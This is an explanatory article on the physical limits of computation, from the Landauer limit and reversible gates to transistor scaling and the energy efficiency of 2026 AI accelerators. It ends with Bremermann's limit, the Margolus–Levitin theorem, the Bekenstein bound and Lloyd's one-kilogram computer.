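# The physical limits of computation, and how far today's hardware is from them

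## What it means for a computer to be near a physical limit

Every step of a computer's calculation takes time, occupies some matter and, in almost all computers in use, turns some energy into heat. The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of nature place on how fast a computer of a given size can run, how much it can store, and how little energy it can use. Physicists have worked on these bounds since about 1960. Whether a present computer is near a limit depends on the limit, the chip and the kind of arithmetic.

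### Bits, gates and joules

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a single 0 or 1. Computers handle bits with transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, a circuit that applies a fixed rule to one or more input bits to produce an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. In CMOS, the transistor technology used in almost all chips today, a bit is a voltage on a tiny capacitance, a place that holds electric charge. Changing the bit means charging or discharging that capacitance, and most of the energy ends up as heat.

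Arithmetic takes many gates. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts 368 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. Most measures of computing power instead count operations on floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. One FLOP is one operation on two such numbers, for example a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

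Precision is the number of bits a machine uses for each number. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, and 16 bits about 65,000. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, while AI programs can work with 16, 8 or even 4. Operations on fewer bits need smaller circuits and less energy. As a rule of thumb, the size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the precision, so a 16-bit multiplication needs about sixteen times as many transistors as a 4-bit one.

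The unit of energy is the joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by one metre. A watt is one joule per second. A machine's energy efficiency, in floating-point operations per joule (FLOP/J), is its speed divided by its power in watts. A single operation uses so little energy that engineers count in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) and attojoules (thousandths of a femtojoule). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

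### How Bennett and Landauer framed the question

In *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (*Scientific American*, 1985), IBM physicists Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer asked how much energy a given computation must use, how long it must take, and how large the machine must be. They wanted answers that would hold for an abacus or a brain as well as for a chip, so they reasoned from physics alone, not from existing devices. Their precedent was the nineteenth-century study of steam engines, in which a practical question about efficiency led to the general science of thermodynamics.

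A process destroys information, in the sense used here, when two situations that were once distinct become indistinguishable. If one rubber ball is dropped from one metre and another from two, friction eventually leaves both at rest on the floor, and nobody can tell which fell from where. An AND gate also destroys information. If its output is 0, the inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and it is impossible to tell which from the output alone. Such operations are irreversible, and they must release heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

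Bennett and Landauer argued that computation has no minimum energy requirement, because a computer can in principle avoid irreversible steps. They described the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. One input controls whether the other two swap places, so anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs. A machine built from such gates accumulates leftover bits, and erasing them would generate heat. The machine avoids this by copying out its answer and then running backwards, which returns the leftover bits to their starting state. Friction remains, but in an idealised machine it shrinks as the parts move more slowly, so given enough time the computation can use as little energy as one likes. Correcting errors does require energy, because putting a stray part back on course discards information about where it had been.

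This left them with no minimum energy for a computation and with open questions about the shortest time for a logic step, the smallest possible parts, the largest possible memory and the decay of hardware. They did not offer the work as advice to engineers, because the limits they had found were "terribly far away from the real limits of modern technology."

### A ladder of energy costs

Four figures give a sense of how far today's hardware is from the physical limits. The first is the Landauer limit. The other three come from a table that Ho and colleagues published in 2023 and are illustrative, because actual energy use varies with the hardware and the task.

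| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.0029 attojoules | 1 |
| Switching one CMOS gate | 100 attojoules to 100 femtojoules | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 femtojoules | about 50 million |
| One access to main memory, per bit | about 5 picojoules | about 1.7 billion |

The figures come from different studies of different devices, so they are not fully consistent. A 16-bit multiplication switches roughly a hundred gates. It could not use only 150 femtojoules if each gate used 100, so the top of the gate range must describe gates that use much more energy than those in a modern AI chip.

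Fetching two 16-bit numbers from memory means moving 32 bits, which takes about 160 picojoules, roughly a thousand times the energy of multiplying them. A chip that fetched new numbers for every operation would use nearly all its energy moving data, so designers work hard to reuse each number once the chip has fetched it.

More recent figures show the same pattern. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) estimate that switching a single state-of-the-art transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules, and that a complete multiply-and-add takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules for the logic alone. Random thermal motion would make a switch operating at the Landauer limit unreliable, so they set the practical floor for dependable digital logic at about 0.4 attojoules, some 140 times that limit. Today's best transistor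 uses about one hundred times the energy of this practical floor.

### Fundamental, technology and economic limits

A fundamental limit follows from laws of nature and holds for any device. Examples are the speed of light and, for devices that erase bits, the Landauer limit. A technology limit holds for one way of building computers, such as CMOS. An economic limit is the point at which further improvement costs more than anyone will pay, or needs more of some input than suppliers can deliver.

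Fundamental limits are often too remote to matter in practice. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) calls such limits loose and cites two calculations, based on basic physics, under which Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 or 600 years. The chip industry's consensus at the time was 10 to 20 years. Deriving a limit also doesn't provide a way to reach it. Lloyd, whose work underlies one of the two calculations, cautioned in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that there is no guarantee anyone will attain the limits he derived.

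Technology limits are closer, but they sometimes move. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and diffraction blurs any pattern much finer than the wavelength. Manufacturers used 193-nanometre light for the chip generations known as 45 to 22 nanometres, although the usual formula seemed to rule out details smaller than about 69 nanometres, even with the best lenses. As Markov explains, they distorted the master pattern so that the blurred image came out right. Diffraction still occurred, but the limit people had derived from it applied to only one way of printing.

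The newest chip-printing machines now face an economic limit. High-NA EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light and wider-angle optics to print finer detail. Ten were running at four customers in September 2026, according to *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026). Wider adoption depends mainly on whether chipmakers can justify the cost, and Intel and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, have judged this differently despite facing the same physics. Intel already uses the machines in volume production for some layers of some processors. TSMC is waiting until their capability, maturity and cost all suit it, according to 华尔街见闻's *最贵光刻机，不好卖了？*. It will start using them in 2030, years after Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

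### One machine measured against all three

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of AI accelerators, chips that do many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. NVIDIA specifies that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips can perform a peak of 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. Dividing by the power gives 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, or about 70 femtojoules per operation. Real work will fall short of the peak rate.

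Comparing this with the Landauer limit requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. Thirty is a reasonable low figure, because Ho and colleagues estimate that a very lean 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors. Erasing 30 bits takes at least 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the Rubin site uses about 800,000 times as much per operation. Greaves's *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation* likewise puts the ordinary chips of 2016 to 2018 about six orders of magnitude above the limit.

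The factor of a million depends heavily on how the bits are counted, however. At the upper end of the same estimate, 3,000 erased bits per operation, it falls to about 8,000. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gets a much larger gap, about 5 × 10¹⁹, by comparing the 1.8 joules needed to produce a token, the word fragment that a language model puts out, with the minimum energy for erasing only the 12 or so bits in the finished token. Because that figure treats all the arithmetic behind the token as avoidable, it is a poor measure of how good the chip is.

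The technology limit is much closer. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips can reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4-bit precision, roughly 340 times the efficiency of the Rubin site. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The comparison also slightly understates the chips' efficiency, because the site's 100 megawatts include more than the processors, while the limit is for the processor alone.

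The site has already reached an economic limit, because its power supply is capped at 100 megawatts. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) describes data centres' shortage of power as the ceiling on the industry's growth, and notes that Nvidia now presents electricity as the scarce resource. Nvidia has an interest in presenting it that way, since it sells efficiency. The shortage is mainly one of power plants and grid connections, rather than a matter of electricity prices. In 2023 an H100, an earlier Nvidia chip, sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of power for it would cost about $3,000. Economic limits can also change quickly. For 2024, Litowitz and colleagues judged that the constraint was the number of chips installed, and that energy was not yet scarce.

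All of these distances depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Each Rubin chip performs 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits but only 33 trillion at 64 bits. If the site's power is divided evenly among the chips, a 4-bit operation uses 0.07 picojoules and a 64-bit operation about 76, so a figure in FLOP/J that omits the precision can mislead by a factor of a thousand. For example, Mamaluy and colleagues give a system-level figure of 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for AI accelerators. That range looks far out of date compared with the 4-bit figure, but it includes the 64-bit figure.

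### Two claims about the room that remains

Much writing on the future of computing rests on the claims that present hardware can still improve greatly and that powerful computing will therefore become tiny, cheap and common.

In MIT Technology Review's *The Computing Trend that Will Change Everything* (2012), Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, argued that their energy efficiency still had much room to improve. He cited a 1985 calculation by the physicist Richard Feynman that efficiency could rise by a factor of at least a hundred billion. By 2009 it had risen by a factor of only about 40,000. Koomey concluded that smaller, less power-hungry devices would proliferate. He expected that within two decades a machine equal to the fastest supercomputer of the day, which drew 12.7 megawatts, would in theory need no more power than a toaster oven.

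The first claim also appears in economics. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) dismisses the objection that physics will soon halt AI-driven growth, arguing that the economy is too far from the relevant fundamental limits for them to matter this century. That argument covers only fundamental limits, and the limits of a particular technology can be much closer. In the Rubin example, the machine is nearly a million times above the Landauer limit but only a few hundred times above the limit for ordinary CMOS.

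The second claim, unlike the first, requires somebody to find a practical way to use the remaining room and to pay for the factories. It also assumes that the energy spent on arithmetic is what keeps powerful computers large and expensive, which is doubtful when fetching a number takes so much more energy than multiplying it. Koomey himself pointed out that nobody had yet determined whether the energy needed to send data was falling as fast as the energy needed to compute. In a small wireless sensor, the radio may well use most of the energy.

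## How computers shrank and became more efficient, 1946 to 2026

ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, debuted in 1946. It drew about 150 kilowatts and could do 5,000 additions a second, so each addition took about 30 joules, enough to lift an apple to the roof of a ten-storey building. Ho and colleagues estimate that modern processors do roughly a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times as much computation per joule. ENIAC's switches were vacuum tubes, glass bulbs a few centimetres long. Most of the improvement came from replacing the tubes with transistors and then shrinking the transistors. In the last few years, much of the improvement has come from doing arithmetic on shorter numbers.

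### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that chipmakers would fit twice as many transistors into the same area every year. Around 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, according to IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* Over twenty years, that revision lowers the predicted increase in density from about a millionfold to about a thousandfold.

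Moore's law describes what chipmakers achieved, and nothing in physics guarantees it. It concerns only how many transistors fit into a given area. If each transistor kept using the same power, doubling the number per square millimetre would double the heat, and within a few generations no cooling system could remove it. For about thirty years chips did not heat up this way, because smaller transistors also used less power.

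### Why smaller transistors used less power

In the early 1970s, Robert Dennard of IBM proposed shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and lowering the supply voltage by the same factor. The electric field inside the transistor is the voltage divided by the distance, so it stays the same, and the smaller device is as reliable as the larger one.

Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V and discharging it again turns an energy of CV² into heat. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the charged surfaces divided by the gap between them. When all lengths and the voltage shrink by a factor of s, the area falls by a factor of s² and the gap by s, so C falls by s. V² falls by s², so the energy of each switching cycle falls by s³.

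The transistor also becomes faster. The charge it has to move, CV, falls by a factor of s², but the current it carries falls only by a factor of s, so it switches in 1/s of the time. The chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can therefore run s times faster. Power is the energy per cycle multiplied by the cycles per second, so the power of each transistor falls by a factor of s². Because s² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the power per unit area does not change.

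| Quantity | Dimensions and voltage both shrink by s | Dimensions shrink by s, voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × s² | × s² |
| Energy per switching cycle | ÷ s³ | ÷ s |
| Clock speed | × s | × s |
| Power per transistor | ÷ s² | unchanged |
| Power per area | unchanged | × s² |

In practice s was about 1.4 for each generation of chips, and a generation took about two years. According to *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011), each generation doubled the number of transistors, made circuits 40% faster, and cut the energy per switch by 65%, without increasing the power of the whole chip. Using mostly Intel's data, Borkar and Chien find that microprocessors became 1,000 times faster in twenty years, and that faster transistors alone account for nearly a factor of 100.

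### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor begins to conduct at its threshold voltage. To switch quickly, it needs a supply voltage well above the threshold, so lowering the supply voltage requires lowering the threshold too. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through. It falls exponentially with voltage, at room temperature by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. The flat transistors of the early 2000s needed 80 to 100 millivolts for the same tenfold drop, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026). Lowering their threshold by 100 millivolts therefore increased the leakage through every switched-off transistor at least tenfold.

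Leakage hardly mattered at first. Ho and colleagues cite measurements in which it was about 0.01% of switching power in the 1-micrometre generation of chips. At 100 nanometres it was about 10%, and the industry forecast that it would exceed switching power by the end of the 2000s. Chipmakers avoided this by no longer lowering the threshold voltage, so from around 2005 the supply voltage could barely fall either.

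They had little choice. Supply voltages were then about 1.2 volts, and ten more generations of 30% cuts would have brought them to about 0.03 volts today. At that voltage, even an ideal transistor would carry less than four times as much current when on as when off. Recent chips run at about 0.65 to 0.7 volts.

If transistors shrink at a fixed voltage while the clock speed rises by a factor of s, power per area doubles in every generation. If the clock speed stays the same, power per area still rises by 40%. Borkar and Chien work through what this meant for a desktop chip of about 2008, with an area of 100 square millimetres and a power budget of 65 watts. A chip filled entirely with logic would have held 75 million transistors and drawn almost 90 watts, while one filled with cache, the small fast memory beside the logic, would have drawn less than 10. To stay within 65 watts, the designers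 had to stop at 50 million logic transistors and use the remaining area for cache.

### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey found that the number of operations computers could perform per joule had doubled at a steady rate since ENIAC. This trend, the energy counterpart of Moore's law, is called Koomey's law. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. Over twenty years, efficiency grows about 10,000-fold at the first rate and about 170-fold at the second.

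Dennard scaling fits the faster rate well, since a 65% cut in energy every two years doubles efficiency about every 1.3 years. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the trend began with vacuum tubes, about 25 years before Dennard's recipe. The date of the slowdown is also less certain than the two rates suggest, because the 40,000-fold rise that Koomey counted between 1985 and 2009 works out at a doubling every 1.6 years, with no slowdown. Starting from ENIAC's 0.033 additions per joule, the two rates together predict about 1.8 × 10¹² operations per joule in 2026, close to what the newest chips reach at 16-bit precision. The match is partly luck, because adding two numbers on ENIAC and multiplying two 16-bit numbers are different amounts of work.

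Borkar and Chien expected each chip generation after 2011 to reduce voltage by 5% and capacitance by 25%. Those reductions would cut the energy used per switching operation by about a third, doubling efficiency only about every three and a half years. Measured efficiency improved faster than that, and the additional gains had to come from chip designers.

### More cores and specialised chips

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a sequence of instructions. Under an empirical rule named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, a core's performance grows only as the square root of the number of transistors in it. Many small cores therefore do more work in total than a few big ones with the same number of transistors. Borkar and Chien give the example of a chip with 150 million logic transistors. With six cores of 25 million transistors each, the chip delivers six units of work.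 With thirty cores of 5 million each, it delivers 13, although each core manages only 0.45. To reach that total, a program must split into thirty parts that can run at once, and many programs can't be split that way.

The other route was specialisation. A general-purpose core uses much of its energy on overheads such as fetching and interpreting instructions. A circuit wired for a single task, such as decoding video, avoids most of these overheads, and Borkar and Chien report that it can be 50 to 500 times as efficient. Programmers seldom used such circuits while ordinary processors kept improving, because a new processor would soon catch up. Once that improvement slowed, specialised circuits became worth the effort.

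AI accelerators lie between the two. They remain programmable, but each instruction controls many arithmetic units, which spreads its overhead across them. This suits neural networks because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers. The overhead is still considerable. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 of 2022 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Circuits for other number formats account for part of the difference.

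### New transistor shapes and meaningless names

Transistors kept improving, mainly through changes of shape. The gate is the electrode that turns a transistor on and off, and the channel is the strip of silicon through which current flows. In a flat, or planar, transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel and controls it from one side. When the channel became very short, current leaked through the part farthest from the gate. From about 2012, manufacturers stood the channel up as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it, a design called the FinFET. The newest chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets, each about 5 nanometres thick, and the gate surrounds every sheet.

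Better gate control makes the current fall more sharply below the threshold voltage. More Than Moore gives 65 to 85 millivolts of gate voltage per tenfold drop in current for FinFETs, and 60 to 75 for gate-all-around transistors. The sharper drop allows slightly lower operating voltages without more leakage, but the best of these devices are already close to 60 millivolts, the minimum for this kind of transistor at room temperature.

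Transistor density is also growing more slowly. Chipmakers halved the area of a transistor every two years for almost half a century, but in this decade halving it has taken closer to five years, according to ServeTheHome's *IBM Outlines Sub-1nm Nanostack Transistor Technology*, and memory cells are shrinking even more slowly. TSMC's forthcoming A16 process moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, a major change in manufacturing. But it makes a test processor core at most 10% denser than the preceding process does, according to a paper summary from the 2026 VLSI Symposium, an annual conference on chip technology.

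The names of chip generations, or nodes, make this slowdown hard to see. A node name once referred to the length of a real feature, but today it is only a label. By More Than Moore's figures, TSMC's "7-nanometre" process holds 108 million transistors per square millimetre and its "2-nanometre" process holds 236 million, an increase by a factor of 2.2. If the names were real lengths, the factor would be about twelve. The names also cannot be used to compare companies, because a "3-nanometre" process holds 224 million transistors per square millimetre at TSMC and 183 million at Samsung.

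### IBM's nanostack

In June 2026 IBM announced a chip technology at what it calls the 0.7-nanometre node. The name refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and the gates on the new chip repeat every 42 to 45 nanometres (IBM, 2026). A post by IBM Research mistakenly described the transistors as 0.7 nanometres wide, which would be about three silicon atoms.

CMOS circuits need two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which until now have sat side by side with a gap between them. IBM puts one type above the other. Its engineers build the p-type transistors on one silicon wafer, bond a thin layer of fresh silicon on top, and build the n-type transistors in that layer. The upper transistors are offset slightly so that wires can reach both levels. The main difficulty is that heat from forming the upper level can damage the lower one. In one comparison IBM showed, conventional processing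 raised the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased gate leakage a hundredfold, while IBM's modified gates largely avoided both problems.

IBM says its sub-1nm technology fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, or about 670 million per square millimetre. That is almost twice the density of the chip it announced in 2021. More Than Moore used a standard industry formula based on the dimensions of typical circuits and got between 382 and 548 million, still roughly twice the density of the best process in production. IBM's figure should be treated with caution, because no manufacturer has yet reached the density it reported in 2021. IBM has shown a working inverter, the simplest CMOS circuit, and expects production in about five years at the earliest. It no longer runs its own chip factories (The Next Web, *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm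 chip technology*, 2026), so another company will have to manufacture the design.

*NanoStack transistor architecture for CMOS 7A node and beyond* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) projects about 70% less power than IBM's 2-nanometre technology at the same performance. A chip that does the same work with 30% of the power does 3.3 times as much work per joule. IBM's press release describes this gain as "70 percent greater energy efficiency", which read literally would mean only 1.7 times as much.

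The factor of 3.3 applies only if designers take the whole benefit as energy savings. They could instead run the chip 50% faster at the old power and get 1.5 times as much work per joule. ServeTheHome expects that most will probably choose something in between. Both figures are projections for transistors and small circuits, and leave out much of the energy a complete chip uses to move data. Even the full factor of 3.3, spread over the five years between IBM's two announcements, would mean that efficiency doubled every 2.9 years, no faster than under Koomey's law since 2000.

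### Fewer bits or better transistors

AI accelerators have improved much faster than their transistors, partly by working with shorter numbers. Comparing chips at the same precision removes that effect. At 32 bits, Ho and colleagues report, the efficiency of GPUs doubled about every 2.7 years over the fifteen years to 2023. At 16 bits, the efficiency of leading AI chips improved by 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. The 16-bit trend still reflects more than better transistors, because designers were also adding matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

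Recent gains in speed and efficiency depend heavily on numerical precision, as Nvidia's step from its Blackwell chips to Rubin shows. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin* that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 4 and 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. Rubin has 40% more processing blocks and a 25% faster clock, which help at every precision. Nvidia also doubled the width of the matrix units, but only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The chip's maximum power rose from between 1,000 and 1,400 watts to 2,300. At 16 bits, power grew at least as much as speed, so the work per joule did not improve. At 4 bits, the work per joule rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

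Over the longer span from the H100 to Rubin, most of the efficiency gain came from using fewer bits. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, and Rubin achieves 1.5 × 10¹³ at 4 bits, eleven times as much. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 1.2 times as efficient as the H100, so the other factor of nine comes from using a quarter of the bits. The 16-bit comparison somewhat understates how much the transistors improved, because Nvidia could have devoted more of Rubin to 16-bit arithmetic but chose not to. Gains from using fewer bits are limited, since two more halvings would reduce 4-bit numbers to a single bit.

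Nvidia's next step is to skip numbers that are zero or nearly zero. With this skipping, it advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin, compared with 35,000 trillion when the chip does all the arithmetic. The higher figure depends on how many zeros the data contain, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the chip will reach it in practice.

### The accelerators of late 2026

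Nvidia now sells Rubin, and AMD launched a competing chip, the MI455X, in July 2026. The table gives each chip's peak speed divided by its power, not counting any speedup from skipping zeros. It includes the Maia 200, which Microsoft uses in its own data centres and does not sell.

| Precision | Nvidia Rubin (2,300 watts), FLOP/J | AMD MI455X (assuming 2,000 watts), FLOP/J | Microsoft Maia 200 (750 watts), FLOP/J |
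|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 8 bits | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 6.7 × 10¹² |
| 16 bits | 1.7 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹² | not stated |
| 32 bits | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | not stated |
| 64 bits | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | not stated |

The speeds come from NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The figures in the AMD column are the least certain and probably too high. AMD has not disclosed the chip's power, which ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts above 2,000 watts. A whole AMD rack uses 245 kilowatts, including networking and everything else. Dividing that power among the rack's 72 chips gives an efficiency of 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/J at 4 bits.

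Rubin's efficiency depends on how much power its owner runs it at. Chu and colleagues describe a second setting at 1,800 watts, which Nvidia considers the most efficient. At that setting the chip loses proportionally less speed than it saves in power, so its 4-bit efficiency is between 1.5 and 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site, at 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, allows only 2,500 watts per chip for the chip itself, its share of the other processors and all the cooling. That is too little for every chip to run at 2,300 watts at once. Nvidia reports that smoothing out the peaks in demand cuts a rack's peak power by 13% when it trains language models. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company expects this and other changes to the power system to let operators install up to 40% more chips on the same power supply.

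At 16 bits, the newest chips on sale from Nvidia and AMD fall short of the trend in energy efficiency. The most efficient accelerator in Epoch AI's data, a chip by Meta, reached 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J in 2024, and growth of 40% a year would have doubled that by now. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview updated in 2026, still gives 40% a year for AI hardware, but the new Nvidia and AMD chips match that rate only if the gains from switching to shorter numbers are included.

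The thirtyfold drop between 16 and 32 bits on Rubin occurs mainly because its matrix units do not handle full 32-bit arithmetic. When Rubin rounds 32-bit numbers so that the matrix units can multiply them, it runs at half its 16-bit speed. The 32-bit row is the fairest comparison with ENIAC, whose ten-digit decimal numbers carried about 33 bits of information. On that basis, Rubin does about 1.7 trillion times as many operations per joule as ENIAC. Only the 4-bit figure, about 460 trillion times, comes near Ho and colleagues' figure of a quadrillion.

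Efficiency at 64-bit precision has fallen. According to AMD, its previous accelerator, the MI355X of 2025, performs 78.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second. It draws up to 1,400 watts, which gives 5.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J. The MI455X, which replaces it, performs 5 trillion and draws more power, so it is less than a twentieth as efficient at this precision.

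## The greatest speed and memory that physics allows

A chip's greatest possible speed depends on how much energy it contains, because quantum mechanics links a system's energy to how fast it can change. A machine could in principle reuse the same energy for every step, so this limit is separate from any limit on efficiency, which depends on how much energy the chip turns into heat.

### Bremermann's limit

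In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no data-processing system, living or artificial, can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. A machine of mass m has at most the energy mc², where c is the speed of light. If it stores each bit in a parcel of energy ΔE, it can hold at most mc²/ΔE bits. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least a time h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Smaller parcels give the machine more bits but make each one slower to read. The two effects cancel, so the machine can process at most mc²/h bits per second, which is 1.36 × 10⁴⁷ per gram before Bremermann's rounding up.

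Bremermann wanted to show that speed alone would never solve problems with huge numbers of possibilities. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the limit he derived for the whole age of the Earth, would process about 10⁹² bits, far too few to check all of the around 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves in chess.

*Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports that physicists have largely disputed the derivation, and Lloyd explains one flaw in it. Under the uncertainty principle, a system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs a certain minimum time to change into a distinguishable state, one that a measurement can tell apart from the original with certainty. The principle doesn't require an accurate energy measurement to take a long time.

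### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

That corrected version, which Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm proved in 1945, still doesn't limit the speed of a machine with a given amount of energy. A system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread of energies, so the minimum time can be as short as one likes. Margolus and Levitin proved a limit based on average energy in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. A system with average energy E above its ground state, the state of lowest energy, needs at least πħ/(2E) to reach a distinguishable state, where ħ is h divided by 2π. It can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second, about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

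The proof starts from the fact that a quantum state is a blend of components, each with a definite energy. Each component behaves like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. The hands all start pointing the same way, and the system reaches a state distinguishable from the first when the hands, weighted by their shares in the blend, cancel exactly. If the average energy is fixed, very fast hands can have only a small share, too small to cancel the slow ones. Margolus and Levitin make this exact with the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for any angle x ≥ 0. When the hands cancel, their average cosine and average sine are both zero. If the average energy is E, their average angle after a time t is Et/ħ. Averaging the inequality over the hands then gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), which sets the minimum time.

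The state that changes fastest is an equal superposition of energies zero and 2E. The phase of the zero-energy part stays fixed while the phase of the other part makes half a turn, which brings the system to a distinct state. The system then returns to its starting state. A system that passes through a long cycle of distinct states changes at only half this rate, so Margolus and Levitin conclude that an extra joule can add at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second. Lloyd uses the higher rate, which applies to gates that flip single bits.

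Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the limit. If a machine divides its energy among a million gates, each has a millionth of the energy and runs at a millionth of the speed, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

### How entropy limits memory

A memory of n bits needs 2ⁿ distinguishable states, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s. The number of bits a piece of matter can store is therefore at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can take. A system with W possible states has thermodynamic entropy S = k ln W, so it can store at most S/(k ln 2) bits, where S is the largest entropy it can have with the available energy and volume. Although a working computer is always in one particular state, this entropy depends on the number of states it could have been in.

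In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a general ceiling on this entropy. For a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the Bekenstein bound is

S ≤ 2πkER/(ħc).

The idea for the bound came from a thought experiment in which someone lowers an object to the edge of a black hole and lets it fall in, adding as little energy to the hole as possible. The object's entropy disappears into the hole, whose own entropy grows with the energy it gains. If the object could hold more entropy than the bound allows, the total entropy would fall, breaking the second law of thermodynamics.

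One counterexample proposed by critics divides a sphere into many thin conducting shells and puts a single photon in one of them. Adding shells gives the photon more possible locations, and so more entropy, but its energy stays about the same. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, replies that E must include the whole system. Shells that confine a photon must contain charged particles, and the mass of those particles raises the bound far faster than extra shells raise the entropy. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out that the radius of the complete system is then unclear. A reformulation by the physicist Horacio Casini avoids these difficulties, and *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes it as widely accepted and proven, although it doesn't fully capture the original idea of a limit set by a region's size and energy.

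### A one-kilogram computer

In 2000 Lloyd applied both kinds of limit to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop.

A one-kilogram computer has a total energy of mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases. The formula 2E/(πħ) then gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

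To find the maximum memory, Lloyd looks for the form of matter with the most possible states for that energy and volume. Energy held in the mass of particles contributes little, because a particle at rest has few ways to vary. Radiation can spread over a vast number of waves, so he assumes the whole kilogram is converted into light. The resulting 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules of light has the most entropy in thermal equilibrium. In one litre, its temperature is then 587 million kelvin, roughly 40 times that of the Sun's centre. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Other kinds of particle would add a little, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

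This computer would be a ball of radiation, which Lloyd compares to "a little piece of the Big Bang". It would look like random heat to an outside observer, but in principle its exact state would be known and would encode the data.

The Bekenstein bound for the same energy and volume is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, some 75 billion times Lloyd's figure. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) explains that they differ because the bound grows in proportion to ER/ħc, while the entropy of a box of radiation grows only as the three-quarters power of ER/ħc. Here ER/ħc is about 2 × 10⁴¹, and its three-quarters power is about 10³¹.

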